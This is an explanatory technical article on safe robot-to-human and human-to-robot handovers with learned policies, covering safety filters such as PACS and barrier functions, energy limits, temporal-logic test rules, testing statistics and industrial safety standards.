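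The correction didn't stop the robot from bumping people's hands. Sixteen people each built a toy radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out 12 movements at a time with the correction, and the other carried out 4 at a time without it. The 12-movement robot finished sooner and needed fewer resets, but it bumped people's hands about 8 times in total, compared with once for the other version. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its slower reactions, since it looked at the scene only about every 0.8 seconds. Most of the transfers went from the robot to the person, but a receiving robot trained in the same way would have the same gap between looks, while the person's fingers were already on the object.

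### Rules in words

A vision-language-action model accepts instructions in words, so an engineer could add "never take an object a person is still using". Developers have begun to test robot models on rules of this kind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV, a set of safety questions for robot models, along with written lists of rules called constitutions. Automatically revising one constitution raised the models' agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

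In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a model's ASIMOV score is the share of its yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's. The score does not measure how the robot's arm moves. A model could correctly judge that it is unsafe to pull a bracket out of someone's hand, while the policy that controls the arm still does so because it misclassifies the person as offering the bracket when they are inspecting it.

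*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, which draws on hospital injury reports. It uses text and generated videos to test whether models recognise physical danger, and images to test whether they follow a robot's operating limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that models did better with text than with video, that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and that small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones. All three weaknesses matter in a handover, because the robot has to see the offer, know how hard its gripper closes and react quickly.

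Generated videos may be unreliable for teaching robots about contact. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a dataset meant to teach robot models to prevent injuries, reports that some of its generated videos show solid objects passing through each other. A robot could not reliably learn about pinching from a video in which a gripper passes through a finger.

Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its July 2026 robot models. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the model that plans a task refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible or asks a person for help. Asking for help is closest to what a robot should do when it can't tell whether the worker has finished with the bracket.

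The same article reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, one of the July models, halts when a person is close and resumes only when the area is empty. Like speed and separation monitoring, this rule works for collecting parts from a tray but not for a direct handover. To allow a handover, an engineer would have to suspend the rule just when a mistake could trap a finger. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

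Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the model both to a reasoning model that assesses safety and to robot-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. Those controllers can act on a measured distance or force even when the model has inferred the worker's intention incorrectly.

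## How a safety filter limits contact while the robot runs

A safety filter sits between a learned policy and the robot's motors. The policy outputs a movement, and the filter passes it on, slows it, stops it or changes it. The filter is a short program compared with the policy, so an engineer can analyse it separately.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on a robot arm that takes blocks from a moving hand. The method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off the path the policy chose.

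### One cycle, step by step

PACS allows a short movement only if the arm could still stop safely afterwards. A stop is safe if the arm can't touch the person before it comes to rest, or if it would have too little energy to hurt them whenever contact is possible.

To check this, the filter calculates reachable sets, which contain every place the arm and each part of the person's body could be within a given time. The set for a hand starts at its measured position, allows for sensor error and delay, and grows at the highest speed the engineer expects of a hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), which describes the filter that PACS builds on, uses 1.6 metres per second for this speed.

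In the tests with a real arm, the policy made a new plan about five times a second. The arm carried out the first six steps of each plan, which PACS joined into one smooth trajectory. The filter then repeated this cycle about a thousand times a second:

1. It reads the latest positions of the arm and the person.
2. It takes the next tiny piece of the trajectory and adds a complete stop along the same path.
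3. It calculates the reachable sets for every moment until the arm would be at rest.
4. Wherever the sets overlap, contact is possible. The filter works out whether the hand could be trapped there, and compares the arm's energy with the limit for a free or a trapped hand.
5. If every moment passes, the arm makes the tiny movement and the filter stores the stop that goes with it. If any moment fails, the arm carries out the stop stored in the last successful cycle.

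The stored stop is still safe because the filter checked it against everything the person could have done in the meantime. An arm that starts from rest therefore always has a stop that the filter has checked. Once the person moves away, the checks pass again and the arm continues along its path.

The arm must slow down to get close to a hand. Römer and colleagues limited each joint to 2 radians per second and its braking to 10 radians per second squared, so a joint at full speed needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time. At a quarter of its full speed, the joint could stop in about 0.05 seconds, and the hand would cover 8 centimetres.

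The filter of Thumm and colleagues uses a map of the fixed surfaces around the robot to check whether a hand could be trapped. It rules out trapping if the hand can't reach a surface, if the gap between the robot and the surface stays wider than the hand, or if the robot is moving away from the surface. It makes similar checks for gaps between two parts of the robot. If both of a person's hands could be in the same gap, it adds their thicknesses.

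The filter saves time by distinguishing contact that could trap a person from other contact. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing similar tasks, then simulated a robot arm working in the same space. With the full filter, the arm covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered without one. Treating every possible contact as trapping reduced this to 82.3%, and stopping before any possible contact reduced it to 59.2%. A simple rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base reduced it to 6.8%.

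### Tests on a real arm

Römer and colleagues tried PACS with a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers step by step into a sequence of movements, and with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations per task and ran every combination in the table 30 times with the filter and 30 without.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time over the limits without filter |
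|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a block from a moving hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a moving hand, vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Sorting blocks next to a person, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Each three-point difference represents one run. Across all tasks, the policies succeeded in 95 of 120 runs without the filter and 96 with it, so if PACS does reduce success, it probably does so by less than ten percentage points.

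Without the filter, the policies exceeded the safety limits 56% of the time on average, with at least one violation in every run; with the filter, there were no violations. A violation means that the arm could have touched the person with too much energy, not that it did. The result with the filter also depends on the same model of human movement that the filter uses, so it is good evidence that the program worked as designed but can't show that the model is right about people. In the feeding task, the measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

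The success figures omit a drop that appeared in simulation. PACS controls the arm's joints, whereas the simulated policies had learned to command the gripper's position. Converting between the two reduced average success on three standard tasks from 91% to 70% before the filter had intervened. Turning on the filter then made almost no further difference, with success at 69% or 72% depending on whether it allowed gentle contact. An engineer who adds a filter to an existing policy should therefore test the whole system, including the conversion.

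### What 0.265 joules means for a hand

For the handover task, Römer and colleagues limited the arm's energy to 0.265 joules when the hand was free to move and 0.014 joules when it could be trapped. Since kinetic energy is ½mv², a limit E corresponds to a speed of

v = √(2E / m).

With an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the arm may move at up to √(2 × 0.265 / 3) = 0.42 metres per second towards a free hand and √(2 × 0.014 / 3) = 0.10 metres per second towards one it could trap. The real limits may be stricter, because Thumm and colleagues count the energy of the whole moving arm, including motion that isn't directed at the hand.

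The filter's limit for a free hand is about a twelfth of the standard's limit for a brief impact, when both are measured as the energy the robot carries. The standard's force and stiffness values for the hand imply 0.52 joules, about twice the filter's limit, but this is the energy that goes into the hand. A robot transfers only part of the energy it carries to a free hand, because it pushes the light hand aside. A 3-kilogram robot moving at 0.42 metres per second transfers only about 0.04 joules. To transfer 0.52 joules, it would have to move at 1.45 metres per second and carry about 3.1 joules.

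The filter's limit can be compared directly with the standard's clamping limit when a hand is trapped, because the hand can't move aside. Using the standard's stiffness for a hand, the clamping limit of 140 newtons corresponds to 0.13 joules, about nine times the filter's limit of 0.014 joules. At the filter's limit, the peak force would be about 46 newtons.

The filter's limits are low because they account for sharp shapes. They are about 30% below the lowest hand limits that Thumm and colleagues set for sharp contact, which come from pig-tissue experiments by Kirschner and colleagues. For blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues use the standard's limit of 0.49 joules, whether the hand is free or trapped. This seems too high for a trapped hand, where it would produce a peak force of about 270 newtons. If the gripper has wide, soft pads, an engineer could start from 0.13 joules instead, which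 would allow the 3-kilogram robot to move at 0.30 metres per second near the bench. But the limits for sharp shapes should apply again once the gripper holds the burred bracket.

### Steering away instead of braking

Many other filters use control barrier functions. An engineer defines a safety margin h, such as the distance between the gripper and a hand minus 10 centimetres, and the filter requires

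rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a constant. With α set to 10 per second, a gripper that has 5 centimetres of margin left may close in at no more than 0.5 metres per second. With 1 centimetre left, it may close in at 0.1, and with no margin left it may not come any closer. Among the movements that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one nearest to what the policy wanted.

The rule restricts only movement that reduces the margin. If the policy commands a diagonal movement past a hand, the filter removes the part towards the hand and keeps the sideways part, so the arm deviates from its path.

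Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier filter in the sorting task, where a person took green blocks from the table while the robot collected red ones. The policy succeeded in 24 runs (80%) with PACS and 13 (43%) with the barrier filter, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In the simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate with the barrier filter was only 4%.

A policy trained by imitation has learned what to do only in situations similar to its demonstrations. When a filter pushes the arm 10 centimetres to the side, the wrist camera shows a view that was not in any demonstration. The policy's next movement is little better than a guess and may take the arm even further from familiar positions. In paths recorded by Römer and colleagues, the barrier filter pushed the arm out of the region that the demonstrations had covered.

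Slowing down doesn't have this effect in PACS, because the policy receives only camera images and joint angles. At half speed, the arm passes through the same positions, and the policy gets no speed reading that would look unusual. A policy that also received the arm's speed might react badly to being slowed. The person doesn't slow down with the robot, though, so a long pause can still create a scene the policy has never encountered.

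Braking alone cannot get a robot past an obstacle that stays in its way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, including Römer, 2026) used a barrier filter to steer the robot around an obstacle placed directly on its usual path. To prepare the policy for the detour, the team recorded the direct movement 50 times instead of 200 and added 150 demonstrations that reached the goal by other routes.

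One vision-language-action model put a sponge in a basket without a collision in 5% of runs with only direct demonstrations. This rose to 65% with demonstrations of varied routes on an empty table, and to 75% with demonstrations of ways around an obstacle. A second model improved from 40% to 75% with either kind of varied demonstration. The filter was still needed with the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the first model hit familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 50% to 65%.

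Despite the poor results in the sorting task, steering doesn't always reduce success, even without new training data. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied a barrier filter to the whole arm and whatever it was holding. In a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks than it did without the filter. Hitting an obstacle can itself ruin a task, so avoiding collisions can help the robot complete it.

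*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a barrier function that caps the arm's energy instead of limiting distance. This is closer to the approach in PACS. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) restrict the policy to movements in a region around the arm that they have established as safe. They report less than half the performance loss of an earlier method, with a safety guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

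A filter that keeps the gripper away from hands would rule out a direct handover, as separation monitoring would. Römer and colleagues left the barrier filter out of their handover comparison for a similar reason. Braking suits the approach to the bracket, while steering could help the arm get around the vice or a lamp on the way.

### Testing the guarantee

The mathematical guarantee of PACS holds only if the sensors locate the person within a known error and delay, the person moves no faster than the engineer assumed, the arm follows its trajectory closely, and the energy limits are right. If one of these conditions fails, the arm may still behave safely, but the proof no longer applies.

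Sensing is probably the weakest of them at a workbench. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system. A depth camera could replace it, but a gripper reaching for the bracket may hide the fingers around it, and the error in their estimated position then has no obvious upper bound. A cautious program would enlarge the hand's reachable set while the fingers are hidden, which would slow the arm further.

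Tests of the arm may not show how well the filter finds a person. Thumm and colleagues measured 100 impacts on a device that imitates trapped body parts, and none exceeded the force limits they had set. But they had entered the body part's position by hand, so the impacts tested only how well the filter controls the arm.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much protection a safety filter can lose when it relies on ordinary cameras. The paper's barrier filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracked a moving object. In simulation, the robot disturbed the object in 27% of runs with the filter and 66% without it. On a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

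Better sensing would have prevented only some of the remaining collisions. In one simulated condition, the robot disturbed the object in 46% of runs without the filter, 22% with the filter and its camera tracking, and 18% when the filter received the object's exact shape and movement. One likely reason for the remaining 18% is that the barrier rule didn't include the object's speed. The filter also had no safe stop. Unlike PACS, it carried out the policy's original movement when it found no movement that satisfied all its conditions.

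The objects moved at only 5 centimetres per second, and the filter updated their positions every quarter of a second. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would cover 40 centimetres between updates. In 6 of 624 runs, the model that identified the object to avoid got it wrong, so the filter protected the wrong object.

Even 1.6 metres per second may be too low for a hand. It is the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment around machines. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the same standard uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand at the higher speed travels 8 centimetres farther in that time, about the width of a palm.

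Thumm and colleagues also assume that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. This assumption suits handovers poorly, because the giver normally moves a hand towards the robot. If the worker brings the bracket forward at 0.64 metres per second while the gripper approaches at 0.42, the relative speed is 1.06 metres per second, and the impact transfers more than six times as much energy as it would to a hand at rest. The robot could avoid this increase by waiting until the hand has stopped.

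Misjudging whether a hand is free would be just as serious, because the limit for a free hand is 19 times the limit for a trapped one. If the worker has moved a vice but the filter's map still shows it in its old place, the arm could press a finger against the vice with 0.265 joules. The peak force would be about 200 newtons, based on the standard's stiffness value.

The energy limit covers only the first impact. If the arm keeps pushing, the force can build up even though the arm is hardly moving, so Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor that made the arm react within 0.1 seconds. A closing gripper needs its own limit because its fingers can squeeze hard while carrying very little kinetic energy. A sensor at the wrist would barely detect the squeeze, since the forces from the two sides cancel out.

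### A gentle robot can still take the bracket

Suppose the worker is filing the bracket and the policy mistakes this for an offer. PACS would slow the gripper as it came near the worker's hands, probably to 0.10 metres per second because of the bench. The gripper could then close on the bracket and pull it away from the worker without any movement exceeding the energy limits.

If the worker puts the bracket down and turns to look for a screw, the filter may let the robot pick up the bracket at full speed, because the reachable sets no longer overlap once the worker's hands are far enough away.

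The handover test couldn't reveal either problem. The robot had to take blocks from a person's moving hand and put them in a box, so getting the block counted as a success, and nobody was supposed to keep one.

Other guarantees leave the same gap. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to hand a stationery organiser to a seated person using only combinations of stiffness and damping that keep the arm stable. Their proof shows that the arm stays stable throughout training and so won't swing out of control, but it doesn't limit the energy of a contact or establish that the person is ready for one.

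### Is a certified layer enough?

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues for a separate safety layer. A capable but unpredictable learned policy runs only while a monitor confirms that the system is in a region where the safety conditions can be enforced. Outside that region, a simpler controller with well-understood behaviour takes over. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned policy, and they can replace it without redoing the safety argument.

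For handovers, the argument is that the robot will never detect offers perfectly, so it should be harmless when it gets one wrong. If a mistaken reach can only bump a finger gently, the worker can pull the bracket back and carry on. Huang and colleagues' results support at least part of this, since even policies trained on detours needed the filter to avoid collisions.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) takes the opposite position, treating physical limits as the last of three layers and requiring the first two to check the user's intention and approve the situation before the robot moves. An experiment with mobile robots in *From Words to Safety* (2025) gives this view some support. A filter that used only geometry rarely satisfied rules that depended on what objects were or what people intended, and most of its runs failed for that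 reason.

A narrower objection is that a filter can hide how bad a policy is. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) points out that a filter does not show which situations the policy already handles safely and which need intervention. If a policy reaches for the bracket 30 times a shift and the filter stops it each time, the robot will injure nobody, but it will keep interrupting the worker, and its safety will depend entirely on the filter's assumptions. Those assumptions can fail unnoticed, for example when a camera slips. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends restricting the system as soon as the evidence for its assumptions becomes too weak, without waiting for a visible violation.

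The two sides disagree mainly about which harms the safety filter has to prevent. A reliable filter with the right limits could be enough if the only harm that counts is injury from a moving arm. If taking the bracket without consent also counts, even a perfectly reliable filter won't be enough, because it has no information about consent.

No filter described here is certified yet. Thumm and colleagues call theirs certifiable, meaning that its mathematics could support a certificate, but a certificate also covers the sensors, computers and wiring. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite an emergency stop whose detection and decision stages should fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. They built a similar certified emergency-stop chain, with a light curtain, around a Unitree G1 humanoid. The certified chain ended where the stop command reached the robot, because the robot's onboard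 computer had no safety rating. They also left the robot's own obstacle detection out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

An engineer could connect the filter to the offer detector. PACS already accepts different energy limits for different tasks, including a limit of zero in the sorting task, which makes the arm stop before it can touch anyone. At the bench, the limit could stay at zero until the detector reports an offer, then rise to the handover values and return to zero if the person withdraws. The filter would then stop the gripper before it touched a worker who was still filing, even if the policy commanded a reach. If the detector reported an offer by mistake, the arm could still touch the worker, but the handover limits would keep the contact gentle. A limit on contact with people doesn't protect an object that nobody is touching, so a bracket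 lying on the bench would need a separate rule, such as a no-go zone around it until the worker has put it in the robot's tray.

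## How to test whether a learned policy waits

A program can check thousands of recorded handovers for violations, but only if the engineer first defines a violation exactly. The rule "Do not close the gripper until the person has offered the object" is not exact enough, because an obvious translation of it into code lets the robot grab a bracket that the worker has offered and then taken back.

### A rule that a program can check

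*Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, 2019) expresses handovers as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. Each formula combines conditions that are true or false at any moment, such as "the hand is within 1 metre of the robot's base". The operator "always" means that a condition holds throughout a period, "eventually" means that it holds at some moment during it, and "until" means that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true.

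One method for a receiving robot uses formulas to set deadlines for reaching the handover position, closing the gripper and carrying the object away. A program then looks for movements that meet the deadlines, and stops the arm if it finds none. Deadlines are useful in a test because without them, a robot that never moves could pass by never closing its gripper too early. The deadlines have to suit the arm's speed limit. In simulation, an arm limited to 0.5 metres per second could meet a 2-second deadline for 2.9% of recorded giving movements, and a 4-second deadline for 97.1%.

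None of these formulas forbids the gripper from closing early. In the versions where the robot waits for the person, a person counts as ready whenever their hand is inside a zone around the robot, so a worker filing a bracket at a shared bench would count as ready all day. Once the gripper reached the bracket, the deadline would even require it to close.

The engineer therefore has to add a prohibition. The obvious translation of the English sentence is

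(not close) until offer,

where "close" means that the gripper starts to close and "offer" means that the person is offering the object. Here is a short invented recording to try it on:

| Time | Worker | Offer | Gripper starts to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Files the bracket | No | No |
| 0.5 s | Holds it out | Yes | No |
| 1.0 s | Holds it out | Yes | No |
| 1.5 s | Takes it back | No | No |
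| 2.0 s | Inspects an edge | No | No |
| 2.5 s | Holds it out again | Yes | Yes |

The recording satisfies the formula, because the gripper stayed open until the first offer at 0.5 seconds. After that moment the formula forbids nothing, so the gripper could just as well have closed at 2.0 seconds, during the inspection. A better rule is

always( not offer → always[0, 0.5 s]( not close ) ).

Whenever the person is not offering the object, the gripper must not start to close during the next half second. The program checks this for each row without an offer. The rows at 0.0 and 1.5 seconds pass. The row at 2.0 seconds fails because the gripper starts to close at 2.5 seconds, when the worker has only just held the bracket out again. The recording would have passed if the gripper had waited until 3.0 seconds and the worker had still been offering the bracket.

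The "offer" column must record what the person intended, not what the robot's detector reported. Otherwise, a robot that mistakes filing for an offer would still pass the test. A simulator can record that intention directly. In tests with people, the giver can follow instructions on a card that the robot can't see, or press a pedal whenever they mean to hand something over.

### Testing with a simulated person

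Researchers in Bristol built tests of this kind for BERT2, a humanoid torso that handed a person parts for assembling a table. Because the robot was giving rather than taking, the tests checked whether it let go too early. It was supposed to release the object only if its sensors indicated that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling.

*Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) describes the method, which comes from testing computer chips. One program generates sequences of human actions, and another plays them to the robot's real control code through a simulated person, in this case a floating head and hand. A third checks for violations, and a fourth records which rules and situations the tests have reached. Without that record, an engineer could conclude that the robot follows a rule when no test had triggered it.

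In a follow-up study, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) compared three ways of generating the actions. They generated 100 sequences at random, another 100 at random except that the person always activated the robot, and four from a model of the handover, choosing paths that led to particular situations.

The purely random tests never reached a release. But in 2 of their 46 runs that triggered the relevant rule, the gripper closed with the person's hand within 5 centimetres, which did not happen in either of the other sets. The four model-based tests triggered every rule, and in one of them the robot hit the person at more than 0.25 metres per second. Finding that collision was probably partly luck, since the researchers had not aimed any of the four tests at collisions. An engineer would do well to use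 both kinds, because random tests include behaviour that nobody thought of and directed tests reach rare situations quickly.

The Bristol group also listed 33 combinations of human action and robot response, 13 of which should never happen. An engineer could make a similar list for a learned policy. For the bracket, it could pair six states of the worker (filing, inspecting, offering, withdrawing, reaching with an empty hand and absent) with five of the robot (waiting, approaching, closing, pulling away and returning). The tests should reach every permitted combination of the 30, and "filing" should never coincide with "closing". The group also counted how many of the controller's 212 statements the tests had run, but that measure is of little use for a neural network, which performs much the same calculations whether the arm waits or grasps.

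### What proof, simulation and people each missed

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) examined the robot BERT2's handover in three ways. They used model checking, in which a program works through every possible sequence of events in a simplified model and calculates the probability that a rule holds. They also ran the real control code in simulation. Finally, ten volunteers practised and then each took an object from the real robot ten times.

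At first, the handover succeeded almost 100% of the time in the model, in 80 of 100 simulations and in 88 of 100 real trials. The model left out the possibility that the robot might drop the object, and it allowed repeated sensor readings until all the sensors were correct. The simulation included drops but made them far too common, at 20% compared with 3% in a separate test of the real robot. The real trials showed that some volunteers pulled too gently for the robot to detect. After corrections, a run of 500 simulations exposed a crash in the control software that had not occurred in any real trial.

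The final success rates were 88.0% in the model, 87.8% in simulation and 88.0% in reality. This agreement is less impressive because Webster and colleagues used the real trials to set the failure rates in the model and simulation. With 100 real trials, the true real-world success rate could also be anywhere from about 80% to 94%.

The rule closest to a requirement to wait was that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready. Model checking found a 100% probability that the robot would follow this rule. The rule applied 53 times in simulation, and the robot never violated it. It never applied in the real trials because every volunteer was ready every time.

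None of the three methods tested how the robot treats someone who is not ready, so the results from two of them are not solid evidence that it waits. In the model, the person always responded correctly and the sensors never registered readiness by mistake. In the simulation, "not ready" meant that the sensors had registered the person as not ready. The pressure sensor missed a pull in 32 of these runs and the location sensor failed in the other 21, so the simulated person was almost certainly ready in all 53.

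A test of a receiving robot can easily repeat this mistake, since people who volunteer for a handover experiment expect to hand things over. The Bristol success rates don't apply to receiving anyway, because a robot that closes its gripper too early when receiving may catch a finger, whereas one that opens it too early when giving drops the object.

Model checking is also harder to use on a learned policy, because an engineer can't write down the policy's behaviour as a short list of states. It works better on the programmed logic around the policy. For example, it could prove that a safety filter never raises its contact limit unless the detector has reported an offer, but it couldn't prove that the report is correct.

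### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a robot violates the rule with probability p in each run. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls it the rule of three and recommends it for samples larger than 30.

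| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on violations |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

Most robotics studies report only 20 to 40 trials of a policy, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). A robot that grabs at the wrong moment one time in ten could still complete 30 trials without a mistimed grab.

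Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's injury rate is no higher than the break-even rate of 1 in 30,000 takes 90,000 handovers without an injury. At 11.4 seconds each, the average in the main NVIDIA test, that is 285 hours of continuous handovers. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 138,000 handovers without an injury. If one injury occurs during the test, reaching 95% confidence takes about 142,000 handovers in total.

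Retraining restarts the count, because the new network may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work, so ninety thousand handovers by one careful colleague would be weak evidence that the robot will wait for a tired stranger in thick gloves.

### Ways to need fewer

Simulated runs are easier to produce than real ones, so researchers have looked for ways to count both, though the benefit seems modest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that one method of pairing real trials with simulated ones reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two sets of results correlate strongly, and not at all when the correlation is near zero. A test that needed 90,000 real trials would still need at least 67,500. If violations are so rare that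 the real runs contain none, the engineer also can't tell whether the simulation predicts them correctly.

Another approach is to search for failures deliberately. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a program that samples simulated conditions broadly, then concentrates on those near the boundary between success and failure. The paper tests the program only on picking up and placing objects, not on handovers, and the program samples each condition independently. At the bench, a distracted worker probably looks away and lets the bracket sink at the same time, so a program that varied gaze and hand height separately would rarely generate that combination.

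*StressDream* (2026) uses a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would record after a given movement, and steers the predictions towards bad outcomes. It sometimes predicted failure for movements that had actually succeeded. The paper suggests that many of those movements were risky and happened to turn out well. That is plausible, but an engineer would have to check each case on a real robot before blaming the policy.

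A search is a good way to reject a policy, since one confirmed violation can be enough. It can't by itself show how often violations would happen at work, because it is designed to find unusual cases. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each kind of case occurs at work. If long inspections make up half of the test but only 1% of the movements at the bench, each violation during a long inspection should count as one-fiftieth of a violation.

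A larger saving comes from splitting the question in two. The extra injuries per handover from mistaken grasps are

a × b × c,

where a is the number of movements per handover that look like offers but aren't, b is the share of these on which the gripper closes, and c is the share of those closings that injure someone. In an earlier example, a worker made 20 offers a shift and held up parts for inspection 300 times, so a is 15.

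If c is 1 in 2,000, as in the earlier calculation of how long to watch, b could be as high as 1 in 225 and the injury rate would still not exceed 1 in 30,000 handovers. But more than once a shift, the robot would grab at a bracket the worker was still using. An employer who thinks the worker's consent matters should therefore set a limit on b directly.

Suppose the limit is one mistaken closing a month, which at 20 shifts a month is one in 6,000 lookalike movements. Supporting that limit takes 18,000 of these movements without a closing, and people can perform them with the gripper disabled. To meet the injury target, c, the probability that a closing causes harm, then only needs to be below 1 in 75. Supporting that takes 225 closings of a working gripper on a dummy hand without a harmful result.

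The saving depends on the dummy hand being where real fingers would be, and on the gripper not closing at other times, such as when the worker reaches past it for a screw. The engineer should check both assumptions. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in both together may be only 90%.

### Measuring how hard the robot presses

To find out whether a closing gripper would harm a person's hand, engineers replace the hand with a measuring device. DGUV describes one that uses springs and plastic plates to imitate the stiffness of different parts of the body. It measures the total force and how the pressure varies across the contact area.

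StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.806-2018* describes an American technical report with tests for clamping and brief impacts. ISO (2023) has since published its own test methods as ISO/PAS 5672. Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* explains that earlier national rules had left points open and partly contradicted each other. The engineer should run these tests with the gripper and a bracket in place.

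*Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021), a protocol from the EU research project COVR, covers a case very close to a failed handover. An operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten the object, and the gripper clamps the operator's hand between the object and one jaw.

Force readings can vary widely even when the robot repeats the same movement. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second. The force averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, and the paper concludes that the robot met the 140-newton limit. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one impact in six would exceed the limit. The paper estimates that without the foam on the measuring device, the average would be 117 newtons and the spread 53, which would put about one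 in three over the limit under the same assumptions. Some of the variation came from how squarely the robot hit the device, but an engineer should still compare the limit with the highest readings rather than the average.

These tests leave out some of what happens in a handover. The American report doesn't cover forces from the person's own movement, such as a worker pushing the bracket forward. ISO's methods exclude friction and shearing, so they don't cover a burr dragged across a finger. A bracket with a burr also needs a separate test because the standards' limits apply only to blunt contact.

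### Why a camera struggles to be a safety function

If safety depends on the robot waiting, the part that makes it wait has to be reliable. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. At level d, a function should fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 assigns a default level to each safety function of a robot application. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default as d for a protective stop and for holding the robot to a reduced speed, and c for an emergency stop. An engineer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The European Union harmonised the new edition under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Until the directive expires in January 2027, a company that follows the standard can therefore presume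 it meets the directive requirements the standard covers.

A camera-based offer detector falls far short of level d. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the invented detector acted on 6 false offers in an eight-hour shift, or 0.75 an hour. That is 750,000 times the highest rate for level d.

The comparison is rough, because engineers calculate a performance level mainly from how often components break and how well the system detects faults. A neural network can mistake an inspection for an offer while the camera, computer and wiring all work, so the usual calculation would miss the error. Testing can't make up for this omission either, because supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in a million hours takes 3 million test hours without one, or about 340 years with a single robot.

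Current guidance on AI in safety functions provides no settled way to certify such a detector. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report sets no binding requirements, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has several parts. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes one that gives guidance on both arrangements. Another, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

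The second arrangement is more practical for now. The safety case can rely on conventional functions that limit force and speed, and the detector is only meant to keep mistaken reaches rare. If the employer also wants to reliably prevent the gripper from closing when the worker hasn't offered the object, the engineer could wire a foot pedal to the safety controller so that the gripper can close only while the worker presses it. Engineers know how to build such a circuit to performance level d, but no performance level rules out a worker getting into the habit of resting a foot on the pedal.

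### A test plan for the bracket

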